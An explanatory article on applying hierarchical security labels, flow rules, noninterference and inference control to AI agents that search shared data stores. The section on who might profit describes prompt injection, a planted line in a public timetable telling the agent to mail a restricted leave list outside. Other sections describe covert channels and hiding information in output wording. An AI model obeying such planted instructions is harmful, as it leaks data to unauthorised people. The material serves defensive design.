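# Access control for AI agents that query data stores with hierarchical security labels

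## Security labels, shared data stores and agents that query them

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may read or change which data. One of its oldest methods gives every record a *security label* showing how sensitive it is, and limits how sensitive a record each reader may see. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, mostly for military computers. The method matters again because organisations have begun to let AI agents search their records. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that chooses during a task what to look up and what to do with the result.

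Keeping each level of secrecy on its own machine would avoid much of the difficulty. According to Red Hat's *Multi-Level Security (MLS)*, an older manual page for the company's Linux operating system, some organisations buy a separate system for each level, but this is often prohibitively expensive. Agents add another reason to share a store, since one planning question may need both a public timetable and a restricted order. Records of different sensitivity are therefore kept in one store, and software has to keep them apart.

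### Levels, categories and the dominance test

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a security label as a piece of information that represents the security level of an object. Most labels in use have two parts. One is the *level*, a position in a ranking such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The ranking need not be military. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a design for vetting the servers that supply agents with tools, includes a health-care ranking that rises from public to internal to patient information, then to sensitive patient information and embargoed research.

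The other part is a set of *categories*, which mark subject matter. NIST describes them as a non-hierarchical grouping that controls access more finely than levels alone. The examples in Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality* are Marketing, Finance, Payroll and Personnel. Access to one of these categories does not grant access to another.

A *clearance* is the highest label that a user or agent may read. To compare a clearance with a record's label, write each as a pair (L, C), where L is the level and C the set of categories. Then

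(L₁, C₁) *dominates* (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

One label dominates another only if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In the standard example, from *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), Top Secret with category A dominates Secret with category A, but Top Secret with A and Secret with B are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other. Someone cleared for Top Secret with A therefore cannot read a record labeled Secret with B, although Top Secret is the higher level.

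Combining records requires the *join* of their labels. The join of two labels is the lowest label that dominates both, which is (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂). For example, the join of Top Secret with category A and Secret with category B is Top Secret with categories A and B. This is the lowest such label because any label that dominates both must have at least the higher level and include every category of each. The order of joining doesn't matter, so software can update the join as each record arrives.

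Denning's theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) is based on the join operation. Whatever a program computes from several records takes the join of their labels. A clearance dominates this join if and only if it dominates each label, so anyone who may read two records separately may also read them together. This makes checking simple, since software can test records one by one. However, the join never has a higher level than the highest of its parts, even when the records reveal more together than any of them does alone.

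The number of possible labels doubles with each added category, so four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. Sandhu reports that a lattice drawn from actual military practice, with the same levels and categories, used 21 of them. How well the scheme suits civilian organisations is less settled. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, assumes that government classifications, patient records and market-sensitive financial information all fit a system of ranks with optional compartments. Red Hat's current Linux manual, *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)*, warns that the policy is complex and maps poorly to typical uses. These positions are compatible, because data may fit the labels neatly even if running every file and program on a machine under them takes a lot of work.

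### A small naval store

A store with four records illustrates the test. Its levels are Public, Restricted and Secret, and its categories are Supply and Personnel. The port timetable (Public, no category) assigns a frigate's berth to a merchant ship from Friday evening. The fuel order (Restricted, Supply) requires the frigate's tanks to be full by Thursday. A list of cancelled leave (Restricted, Personnel) recalls the frigate's crew for Friday. The sailing order (Secret, Supply and Personnel) sends the frigate to sea on Friday and names its destination.

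The agent's clearance is Restricted with both categories. The dominance test gives this result:

| Record | Label | Is Restricted at least as high as its level? | Does {Supply, Personnel} include its categories? | May the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port timetable | (Public, ∅) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel order | (Restricted, {Supply}) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelled leave | (Restricted, {Personnel}) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
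| Sailing order | (Secret, {Supply, Personnel}) | No | Yes | No |

The sailing order is a *hidden item* for this agent, meaning a record whose label the agent's clearance does not dominate. An agent cleared for Secret with only the Supply category could not read it either, but because of a missing category rather than too low a level. Of the twelve labels possible in this store, the first agent's clearance dominates eight, and the other four are all Secret.

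Passing the test does not guarantee access. Red Hat's system combines labels with ordinary file permissions, so if the owner of a Secret file blocks other users, even a reader with Top Secret clearance cannot open it. In the naval store, the personnel office could withhold the leave list from the agent in the same way.

A clearance also belongs to a person, and a program acting for that person may run at a lower level. In Sandhu's example, a user with Top Secret clearance logs in at the Secret level, so everything he runs in that session has only Secret access. In the same way, an officer with Secret clearance can use an agent that has access only up to Restricted.

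### Agents, contexts and indexes

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. Anthropic defines a model's *context* as the set of tokens included when someone samples from the model. An agent's context consists of its instructions, the user's request, the records retrieved so far and anything else the surrounding software has added. The agent runs in a loop in which the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then writes another request or a final answer.

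This loop makes an agent harder to authorise than a conventional program. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that programmers of ordinary distributed systems fix the sequence of calls in code, whereas an agent chooses its sequence at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with retrieved data. In the naval store, reading the fuel order may prompt the agent to search for the crew list. An administrator therefore cannot list in advance exactly which records a task will access.

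An agent can still carry a label that reflects what it has read. Denning allowed a running process to be labelled either by its owner's clearance or by the history of the classes it has had access to. For an agent, the second method gives the *context label*, the join of the labels of everything it has read so far in the task. After the agent reads the timetable, its context label is Public. Reading the fuel order raises the label to Restricted with Supply, and reading the leave list raises it to Restricted with both categories, which equals the agent's clearance. The rules on reading and writing then use this label to limit what the agent may send, and to whom.

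The agent usually searches an *index* instead of reading the store directly. An index is a second data structure built from the records so that a search need not go through them all. A lexical index lists the records that contain each word. A semantic index holds *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. To search it, software computes the embedding q of the query, compares it with the embedding d of each record, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), and returns the few records with the highest scores. A query about "bunkering", the shipping trade's word for refuelling, can therefore find the fuel order even if the order never uses the word. Microsoft calls the step of supplying such sources to a language model *grounding*, and researchers mostly call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

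An index is in effect a partial copy of the store, so its entries need labels too. The sailing order's embedding is computed from Secret text, so under Denning's principle it should also be labelled Secret. Indexing software usually cuts long documents into chunks and stores each chunk as a separate row. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a hosted search service, tells customers to copy the document's label to every chunk row, because otherwise the service does not filter references to single chunks. Without those copies, a reader could receive unlabelled pieces of a correctly labelled report.

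### The path of one query

Suppose a supply officer with the same clearance as the agent asks it, "What does the frigate still need before the weekend?" The request passes through six stages, each of which can have an access control.

1. The application receives the question and identifies the officer. A control here can refuse unknown users or fix the clearance for the session.
2. The application asks the search service for access on the officer's behalf. The service can check the application, the officer, or both.
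3. The agent writes a search query and the index scores records against it. Software can remove forbidden records before this step (*pre-filtering*), and encryption can limit what the machine holding the index learns from it.
4. The service returns the best matches. If the search ran over everything, software has to remove forbidden records now (*post-filtering*).
5. The permitted text enters the agent's context. A control can update the context label here, or keep the text away from the part of the agent that plans further actions.
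6. The agent answers, searches again, or sends something elsewhere. A control can compare the context label with the clearance of whoever would receive the output.

At the second stage, the officer and the agent may have different clearances. The cautious rule is to search with the highest label that both clearances dominate. In Denning's lattice this label is the meet, the counterpart of the join, and it consists of the lower of the two levels and only the categories the clearances share. If the officer's clearance were Restricted with Supply alone, the results would not include the leave list, even though the agent could read it when working for an officer cleared to see it.

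Azure AI Search does much of this in a feature that Microsoft offers as a preview in 2026. The calling application needs a role that permits it to query the index, and the request also carries a token that identifies the user. After scoring, the service reads the label stored beside each document and leaves out any document whose label does not give that user the right to extract content. Microsoft's policies grant rights label by label and do not compute dominance, but the check happens at the point where a dominance test would. If the service cannot evaluate the labels, for example because the policy system is down, a request on behalf of a user fails and returns nothing. The service uses the labels as they stood when it last indexed the documents. If someone raises the fuel order to Secret at noon and the next indexing run starts at midnight, agents cleared to Restricted could still find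 it for twelve hours.

The last stage needs its own decision. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that reads approved records, may send them to a hosted service for processing, delegates the review of a draft and delivers the result outside the organisation. Each step crosses a boundary, and permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent that may read the leave list still needs separate permission to mail it to the harbour office.

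### Three ways of failing

In a *forbidden read*, the agent obtains the text of a hidden item. Stale labels and unlabelled chunks can both cause forbidden reads. A careless message can also cause one indirectly. If the agent pastes the leave list into a note for a harbour clerk with Public clearance, the clerk receives a record that the clerk's clearance does not dominate.

A *side channel* is an unintended signal that depends on hidden items. Even if an agent never receives a hidden item, a search that takes slightly longer, or returns nine results where the agent asked for ten, may reveal that something relevant exists. Sandhu describes a deliberate version, called a *covert channel*, in which a Secret program occupies large amounts of memory so that an Unclassified program can read the shortage as a message. Without countermeasures, he writes, such channels can carry several million bits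 per second. Both Denning and Sandhu place covert channels outside the label model, so a system can apply every label rule correctly and still leak information.

*Inference from permitted data* can reveal restricted information even when every access check works and the machine leaks nothing. The three records that the agent may read show that a frigate has full tanks, its crew has been recalled and its berth is promised to another ship from Friday evening. An agent or a person who combines them can conclude that the frigate sails on Friday, which is part of what the sailing order says, though they can't learn the destination. The join of the three labels is still only Restricted with both categories, so the combined records pass the dominance test. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) places who can access retrieved knowledge and what can be inferred from it in a single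 layer of defence, but the two problems need different remedies. A correct test on every record stops direct forbidden reads but does not prevent this deduction.

### Who might profit

The user behind the agent is the most obvious potential attacker. A user may have a lower clearance than the agent and try to use it to read data above their own level, so Microsoft limits Microsoft 365 Copilot to data that the signed-in user already has permission to see. A user with the right clearance can still ask a long series of narrow questions and combine the answers to infer more sensitive information.

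An agent may misread its task and send a correct answer to the wrong person, or it may follow instructions planted by someone else, even someone without clearance. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attackers without high privileges who hide instructions in low-classification documents; checking the user's identity before retrieval does not help once the model has retrieved such a document. In the naval store, anyone who can edit the Public timetable could add a line telling the agent to mail the leave list to an outside address, and every read in that attack would pass the dominance test. An agent may also be compromised before it is deployed. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives agents a separate integrity attribute because some come from public hubs, unvalidated or with malicious instructions built in. The US government's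 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also lists hijacking among the risks of agent systems.

Sandhu, writing three decades before such agents existed, assumed that human users could be trusted not to leak what they read but that their programs could not, because a useful text editor may contain hidden code that copies its owner's files for somebody else. An AI agent should be treated like these programs, so the access rules have to hold even if its user is loyal and the agent is working for someone else.

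The operator of the storage server, often an outside cloud company, can copy the records and the index without querying the agent if they are not encrypted. Even if they are encrypted, the operator may still see the *access pattern*, the record identifiers that the server returns for each query. For example, an operator who cannot decrypt the sailing order might still notice that fleet headquarters has fetched the same record eleven times since Wednesday. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes encrypted and isolated retrieval systems among its defences, but these commonly sacrifice some speed, usefulness or search quality.

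## Theory of permitted flows: what label rules prove

The dominance test stops an agent cleared to Restricted from opening the sailing order, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading the leave list, as it is allowed to do, and pasting it into a notice that anyone can see. Preventing that takes a rule about writing as well as a rule about reading. Researchers in the 1970s worked out what the two rules guarantee together. Most of their results carry over to agents, but a large complication is that nobody can reliably tell which of its inputs a language model used for a given sentence.

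### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gives a general mathematical model of a secure computer as a machine that can move only from one secure state to another. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) condenses the model into two rules, "no read up" and "no write down".

To state them, write A ⊑ B when label B dominates label A. Let p be the label at which a program is currently running, which may never exceed the program's clearance. The program may

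- read a record a only if label(a) ⊑ p, and
- write to a place b only if p ⊑ label(b).

Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, distinguishes two ways of writing. A program may append without reading to any place whose label dominates p. If it also reads what it is editing, the read and write rules both apply, so the place's label must equal p.

The second rule exists to constrain programs. Nobody imposes it on people who work with paper because, as Landwehr explains, a clearance marks a person as trustworthy. Sandhu's text editor, which secretly copies its user's files for somebody else, is a *Trojan horse*. It runs on behalf of a cleared reader, so all its reads are permitted. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, ordinary operating systems could usually keep users' programs apart but could not stop a Secret user from tricking a Top Secret user with a Trojan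 horse.

Bell's argument for the second rule applies even to programs without malicious intent. A program that can read a high record and write to a lower place at the same time might copy the record into that place. The lower place would then hold information more sensitive than its label indicates. Every later check on that place would rely on a false label, and the system would have lost control of who reads the information. The system therefore has to refuse that combination of accesses.

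The same argument applies when a planted line in the port timetable tricks an agent into mailing the leave list to an outside address. The first rule blocks nothing in this attack, but the second blocks the message even if no software recognises the planted line as an attack. It does so because the agent is running at Restricted with Personnel and an outside address counts as Public.

Bell exempted "trusted subjects" from the second rule if someone had shown that they would not mix information of different levels. Landwehr complains that the security model gives little guidance on which programs qualify. A language model that reads text written by outsiders is a poor candidate for this exemption, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the language model as an untrusted component and puts the checks in the software around it.

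The two rules protect only secrecy, so the planted text can still flow up into a Secret file and corrupt it. Later researchers added separate integrity labels to address this problem.

### Denning's flow relation

Denning replaced access rights with a single relation, A → B, meaning that information of class A may flow into class B. For security labels this is the ⊑ above. She derived most of the lattice properties of these classes from the requirement that the rules be consistent. If a program may copy a to b and b to c, it must also be allowed to copy a to c, because otherwise two permitted copies would achieve a forbidden one. If it may store a + b in c, it must be allowed to store a there, since it could do so anyway by setting b to zero. Conversely, if a and b may each flow into c, so may anything computed from both, because a program could copy them there separately and combine them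 afterwards. The label of a combined value therefore has to be the join of its parts' labels.

If no agent's label falls between a read and a later write, the two rules ensure that information from a record can reach only places whose labels dominate the record's. When an agent with label p reads record a, label(a) ⊑ p. When it later writes to b, p ⊑ label(b), so label(a) ⊑ label(b). If another agent reads b and writes to d, the same reasoning gives label(b) ⊑ label(d), and so label(a) ⊑ label(d). The argument extends to chains of any length and does not depend on the agents' goals or beliefs.

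The proof assumes that the labels were initially right and that every transfer passes a check. Denning considered the second assumption the main difficulty, because programs also move information without copying it. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment to b never ran. She calls this an *implicit flow*.

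Agents often produce implicit flows. Suppose an officer says, "If the leave list shows that anyone has been recalled, book a tug for Friday." The booking copies nothing from the list but reveals that someone has been recalled. If there is no booking, anyone who knows of the instruction can infer that no one has been recalled. A filter that looks for copied text would miss both leaks. The context label therefore has to govern every action the agent takes, including bookings, searches on outside websites and the choice of whom to write to.

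### Where the agent may write after each read

Suppose the naval agent can write to five places: the port notice board (Public, no category), the supply log (Restricted, Supply), the personnel log (Restricted, Personnel), the duty officer's file (Restricted, both categories) and the fleet folder (Secret, both categories). Its context label starts at the lowest label and rises as the agent reads data.

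| Latest record read | Context label | Places it may still write to | Permitted labels, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port timetable | (Public, ∅) | All five | 12 |
| Fuel order | (Restricted, {Supply}) | Supply log, duty officer's file, fleet folder | 4 |
| Leave list | (Restricted, {Supply, Personnel}) | Duty officer's file, fleet folder | 2 |

Once the agent has read the fuel order, it can no longer write to the notice board. It also cannot write to the personnel log, because people cleared only for Personnel may not see Supply information. After it reads the leave list, it cannot write to the supply log either. It therefore cannot note there that the tanks must be full by Thursday, even though that fact comes from the fuel order alone. The rules would have allowed the note if the agent had written it before opening the leave list.

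A *fixed label* avoids such surprises. The administrator runs the agent at (Restricted, {Supply, Personnel}) from the first step, and the agent may write to the same two labels throughout, even if it reads only the timetable. A *rising label* allows more at the start but can block the agent partway through a task. The agent can reduce this risk by writing to low labels first, but it often can't know what label a search result will carry until the result arrives.

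Rising labels are an old technique. The ADEPT-50 time-sharing system, which the Pentagon used in several places, kept a "high-water mark" for each job. A new file received the highest level among the files the job had opened since log-in, and all of their categories. Landwehr reports that users found the interface acceptable but that the method could overclassify data, because the mark never fell during a session. He expected routine overclassification to lead to routine downgrading, which would make a mistaken or malicious downgrade harder to spot.

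The same process in agents is *label creep*. If an agent reads ten records, each carrying one of eight categories at random, its context label will on average include about six of the eight, and few readers may hold all six. Memory makes this worse, because an agent that saves a note after reading the leave list has to give the note its whole context label, even if the note is about fuel. The next session that loads the note starts at that label. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes labels on agents' memory because an agent otherwise cannot separate one user's habits from a group's unpublished plans. These labels would stop the leak, but they would also carry the creep from one session to the next.

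An administrator can slow the rise of an agent's label by giving the fuel question and the leave question to two agents that never see each other's records. Software can also keep a search result in a sealed variable, which the agent passes to a tool without reading the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses variables of this kind to hide untrusted data from the model that plans the task. Sealed variables keep the label down only while the plan doesn't depend on their contents, because the label has to rise once the agent reads them.

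Denning found that letting the labels of stored files rise in the same way, so that a write never fails, can leak information. An agent that has read the leave list could either write to a Public note, which would raise the note's label, or leave it alone. Anyone with Public clearance would then see whether the note had disappeared, and its disappearance could signal "yes". The Bell–LaPadula model closes this channel by keeping the labels of files in use fixed, so the write fails and the note stays visible in either case.

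### An agent acting for a user

The previous section gave the cautious rule for an agent and a user with different clearances, which is to search with the meet of the two. The reason is that a retrieved record flows to two places, the agent's context and the user's screen. If u is the user's clearance, g the agent's and u ⊓ g their meet, then by the definition of a greatest lower bound

label(a) ⊑ u and label(a) ⊑ g, exactly when label(a) ⊑ u ⊓ g.

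The meet of two clearances gives access to exactly the records that both clearances allow. If an officer is cleared to Secret with Supply and an agent is cleared to Restricted with both categories, their meet is Restricted with Supply, so the search covers the timetable and the fuel order.

Checking only the agent's clearance or only the user's would leak data. If the system checked only the agent's, the officer would receive the leave list, which requires a category he lacks. If it checked only the user's, a fleet commander cleared for everything would pull the sailing order into an agent not cleared to hold it, perhaps one that runs on another company's servers.

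The system could instead let the agent read whatever its own clearance allows and check the answer before it reaches the officer, which would be just as safe but much less useful. Once the agent had read the leave list, the officer's clearance would no longer dominate the agent's context label, so the check would block the whole reply, including the part about fuel.

ADEPT-50 applied the same rule to people and terminals. A job received the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels, and only the categories that both had.

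### Noninterference

A system can obey the Bell–LaPadula rules, which constrain reads and writes, and still leak. Landwehr cites a memorandum by Jonathan Millen, who pointed out that the reply to a refused request can carry information. If the agent asks for the sailing order by name and the store returns "access denied" instead of "not found", the agent learns that the order exists.

A stricter definition looks only at what an observer can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 under the name *noninterference*. In the words of SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other domain". In symbols, let w be any sequence of commands that users give the machine, let u be one user, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the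 commands of everyone whose activity u may not observe. Then

out_u(w) = out_u(purge(w)).

The user u sees what he would have seen if the others had never touched the machine.

For an agent that queries a store, noninterference is easier to define by comparing two stores. Let S and S′ be stores that differ only in items hidden from clearance c, and let q be any querying strategy, including one whose queries depend on earlier answers. A deterministic system satisfies noninterference at c if out_c(S, q) = out_c(S′, q) for all such S, S′ and q, where out_c is the output visible at c.

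A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same store can differ. The condition then has to apply to probabilities. For every possible output o,

Pr[out_c(S, q) = o] = Pr[out_c(S′, q) = o].

Each answer must be possible in both cases and have the same probability in both. Suppose an agent describes the frigate as "ready to leave" in 60 percent of fresh sessions if the sailing order exists, and in 40 percent if it doesn't. One answer proves little, but someone who asks in a hundred sessions and goes with the majority will correctly guess whether the order exists about 98 times out of 100.

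Pre-filtering meets the condition if the filter is correct and nothing else in the system depends on hidden items. The output then depends only on the permitted records, the questions and some random numbers, which are the same for S and S′. Post-filtering can fail the condition because removing a hidden item after the search can leave the agent with fewer results than it asked for.

The equation restricts only what out_c counts as output. If out_c covers only the text of the answer, a system may satisfy the equation and still reveal hidden items through response time, the number of results, error messages or the size of the bill. Landwehr observes that models of this family treat each change of state as instantaneous, so people who use them tend to overlook timing channels. An analyst can add response time to out_c, but then response times have to be the same with and without the hidden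 items. According to an account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, closing one such channel would require the scheduler to reserve processor time for the higher levels and leave it idle when they don't need it.

The equation also holds the permitted records fixed, so it does not cover what a reader can deduce from the fuel order, the leave list and the timetable together.

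### Why a model's output takes every label

In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which variables affect each result, but in a language model each new token may depend on any earlier one. Under Denning's rule, the output's label is therefore the join of all the input labels. Kolluri and colleagues use this as the default and call it a conservative over-approximation. The true dependence may be smaller, but no one can bound it in advance, and underestimating it would invalidate the proof.

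When labels are sets of permitted readers, the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text derived from both. If the text draws on a few more documents, there may be no one left who is permitted to read it.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, conclude that if every model call's output carries the union of its input labels, each piece of data soon carries the label "everything" and tracking labels becomes pointless. They call this *label explosion*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by some of the same researchers, repeats the argument.

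The argument describes the mechanism correctly but somewhat overstates the result. In the naval store, the join does no harm if the answer goes to an officer cleared for both categories, who could have read every source himself. It causes problems when an agent reads widely and then has to write for people with fewer clearances, and in long-running agents with shared memory, where labels from one task carry over to unrelated ones. Many useful agents work in these ways, so the problem is still serious.

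*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three research directions. The most developed in theory is to replace all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which measure, in bits, how much information an output carries about each input. If the sailing order names one of sixteen equally likely ports, its destination carries four bits of information, and a truthful yes-or-no answer can release at most one. Four well-chosen questions release all four, so a system with graded labels has to keep a running total for each reader instead of judging each answer separately. A limit on the average leak is also a weak guarantee, because an agent that prints a 10,000-bit leave list once in a thousand sessions leaks only ten bits per session on average.

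Another proposal is to remove or alter an input and measure how the distribution of the agent's actions changes. This amounts to testing noninterference for one record at a time. The test can miss a dependence when two records contain the same fact. For example, if a duty roster also shows the recall, deleting either document alone may change nothing, even though the answer came from the pair. A finite test also can't cover every question an attacker might ask.

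The third idea is to extend such tests to the model's internals until researchers have a simplified algorithm that faithfully describes the model, and then to track labels through that algorithm. This would allow the kind of analysis that Denning could do on programs, but it is still a research proposal.

Software can also label each message, web page or tool result separately, which helps more modestly. If a tool copies one of them unchanged, the copy can keep the original label. But once the model has read several of them, anything it writes takes the join of their labels.

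### Declassification

Instead of measuring a flow, an organisation can authorise it. *Declassification* is the release of information to a lower label than its own, by someone entitled to decide. Every organisation needs it. For example, the harbour office must know when to send a tug, but the agent that works out the time has read Restricted records.

Strict noninterference forbids any such message. Mullins describes the formal fix, *conditional noninterference*, which lets high-level activity affect what low-level users see only through a dedicated downgrader. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, treats the "interferes" relation in such policies as intransitive. Secret may flow to the downgrader and the downgrader to Public, but Secret may not flow to Public directly. These policies give up the transitivity on which Denning's proof depends,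 but only at the downgrader, where people can concentrate their checking.

For a store S, let D(S) be the information the organisation has decided to release. Any two stores with the same permitted records and the same D(S) must now give the same output distribution. Someone at Public clearance may learn the tug's time but nothing else about the hidden items.

The hard part is ensuring that only D(S) gets through. A duty officer who approves a paragraph written by the agent sees its plain meaning, but the wording could encode something else. Landwehr noted in 1981 that a program could hide information in the line spacing of its printed output. It is safer for the officer to release a value from a short fixed list. A choice among four departure slots, for example, can carry at most two bits.

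Researchers largely agree that declassification is needed, but agree less about who should trigger it. Kolluri and colleagues have a person approve individual actions. They decided against letting their agent ask a person to lower a document's label, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Their policy lets the agent send a message without approval if all recipients may read the data, or if the agent decided to send it in a context free of untrusted text. The second condition lets an officer have the agent mail a report to a new address, but stops text planted in the timetable from triggering the same email. The policy assumes that the officer has the authority to release the report, which a strict label system would check separately.

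### The label of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on an organisation's own records and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights are computed from the base model and the training records, so under Denning's rule for computed values they take the join of all their labels. A model that starts from Public weights and trains on the fuel order and the leave list is Restricted with both categories. If the training set includes the sailing order, even as one record among a million, the model is Secret with both categories.

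The weights affect every token the model writes, so they count as an input to every answer. An agent built on the Secret model therefore starts each task with a Secret context label and may answer only people cleared for all of the training data. Pre-filtering the search doesn't help, because changing the sailing order could still change the weights and therefore the distribution of outputs. The proof for pre-filtering no longer applies in this case.

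Labelling a model with the join of its training data is as conservative as the rule for contexts, and perhaps more so, since one record in a million may have almost no effect on the model. But someone may still be able to extract a record even if the average influence of records is low. An organisation can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each clearance in use, on only the records that the clearance dominates. It can also leave the base model unchanged and supply records through search, where software can check each one. Releasing a model below the join of its training data declassifies everything in that data and requires the same authority.

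## Theory of inference: what permitted answers can reveal

The label rules limit where a record's contents may go, but not what a reader may infer from records it is allowed to open. The join of the labels on the fuel order and the leave list is only Restricted, yet a reader who has both can infer the likely date in the Secret sailing order.

### The sailing date in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how strong the hint is. Suppose the frigate sails in one week out of ten, so an agent that knows nothing else puts the chance for this week at 10 percent. Suppose also that the tanks have to be full by Thursday in 60 percent of the weeks when the frigate sails and 10 percent of the weeks when it stays. This fuel order is then six times as likely in a sailing week, and that factor of 6 is its *likelihood ratio*. If headquarters cancels leave in 80 percent of sailing weeks and 20 percent of the others,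 the leave list has a likelihood ratio of 4.

The rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. A chance of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are

(1/9) × 6 × 4 = 24/9,

which is a probability of 24/33, or about 73 percent. The fuel order alone would have taken the agent to 40 percent, and the leave list alone to 31 percent. The Public timetable, which gives the berth away from Friday, would add to the evidence. With a ratio of 3 it would bring the agent to 89 percent.

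Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the records are independent given whether the ship sails. If the base also fills tanks and cancels leave together before inspections, the leave list adds less evidence. If the two always occur together, the list adds none, and the agent's estimate stays at 40 percent.

The store still satisfies noninterference, because if an administrator deletes the sailing order, the agent receives the same records and still arrives at 73 percent. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey for the US National Computer Security Center, use this fact to distinguish inference from covert channels. A covert channel needs something at the high level to send the signal, whereas an inference works even if the high record was never in the database.

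Noninterference holds the permitted records fixed while the secret ones vary, but in reality a change in the secret facts can also change the permitted records. If headquarters had not planned to send the frigate to sea, nobody would have ordered the fuel. A staff officer who knew about the plan revealed information about it at the Restricted level by writing the fuel order, before any access-control software was involved.

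### Wrong labels, or labels on the wrong thing

On one reading of the example, the permitted records are labeled too low. Ashby and colleagues cite Catherine Meadows's "Basic Security Principle", under which a data item's label should dominate the labels of all data affecting it. The Secret plan affected the fuel order, so the fuel order should be Secret too.

Relabelling has drawbacks, however. The depot cannot deliver fuel under an order that its staff may not read. Ashby and colleagues add that some data is already public, or must be by law, and that raising one item's label can open a new path to the secret. For example, if the frigate's fuel order disappears from a log that still lists every other ship's, the gap is itself a clue. It is also hard to compute which labels would block a known set of inferences while hiding as little data as possible. Su proved a version of this problem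 NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the database grows. An organisation could avoid these problems by labelling everything Secret and clearing everybody for it, but then many more people could read the sailing order itself.

The other reading is that the labels correctly protect records, but the navy wanted to protect the fact that the frigate sails on Friday, and no rule covered that fact. Ashby and colleagues complain that designers often describe inference problems in terms of labels on tables without saying what information needs protection. This reading fits the naval store better, because the depot and the personnel office both need their records at Restricted.

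As a compromise, some organisations give a collection a higher label than any of its parts. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though every entry is unclassified. With such a rule, software can no longer check records one at a time, as it can with Denning's lattice. Someone also has to decide how many entries can be combined before the higher label applies. Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound.

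### The inference problem in multilevel databases

Database researchers of the 1980s and 1990s studied *multilevel* databases, which store data with different security levels in the same tables. They called it the *inference problem* when users could deduce higher-level information from the lower-level data they can see. Researchers at SRI distinguished three kinds of inference channel. In a deductive channel, a user can prove the high fact from low data. In an abductive channel, the user must also make plausible assumptions to complete the proof. In a probabilistic channel, the low data makes the probability of the high fact exceed an acceptable limit. The fuel order and the leave list form a probabilistic channel.

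Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about y in bits, and Hₓ(y) the uncertainty that remains on average once someone knows x. Then

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y).

The result is 0 if x gives no information about y and 1 if x determines y. In the naval example, knowing each week whether there is a fuel order and whether headquarters has cancelled leave gives about 0.37. This average hides what happens in a week when both signs appear. The agent's uncertainty then rises from 0.47 bits to 0.85, because 73 percent is closer to 50 percent than 10 percent is. A security officer would call that a leak, but the measure counts it as a gain in secrecy for that week. Denning and Morgenstern's own objections were that Hₓ(y) is difficult or impossible to determine in practice, and that the measure ignores computing effort, so it treats an encrypted message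 as revealed because anyone could in principle try every key.

Most of this work made the *closed-world assumption*, under which both the evidence and the conclusion are in the database. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, show that a user can get past a label with little outside knowledge. In their example, a user who knows that every warship carries the same weapons can infer records of a ship's weapons that he has no permission to read.

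Donald Marks found a test that avoids the difficulty, but only for inferences that are certain. If the database holds both the low data and the high data, an analyst can check whether the low data ever occurs without the high data. If it does, no chain of reasoning, even with outside knowledge, can lead with certainty from the low data to the high data. With the numbers above, the frigate has full tanks and a recalled crew but stays in port about one week a year. One such week in the files is enough for the pair of records to pass Marks's test, although the pair still raises the chance of sailing to 73 percent.

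Ashby and colleagues conclude that a general solution is impossible because no system can account for external knowledge and human reasoning. The partial solutions either change what the low-level user sees or check each answer before giving it.

### Cover stories

Hiding a value can draw attention to it. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996, *NCSC Technical Report*) give the example of a Flight 007 carrying alien spacecraft debris, where the identity of the cargo is Top Secret. Ground staff with Secret clearance see the crates being loaded. If the cargo field on their screens is blank, they will guess that the cargo is Top Secret and become curious about it. The database can instead show them "weather balloon debris" and show the true cargo only to Top Secret users. Keeping several versions of the same record at different levels is called *polyinstantiation*.

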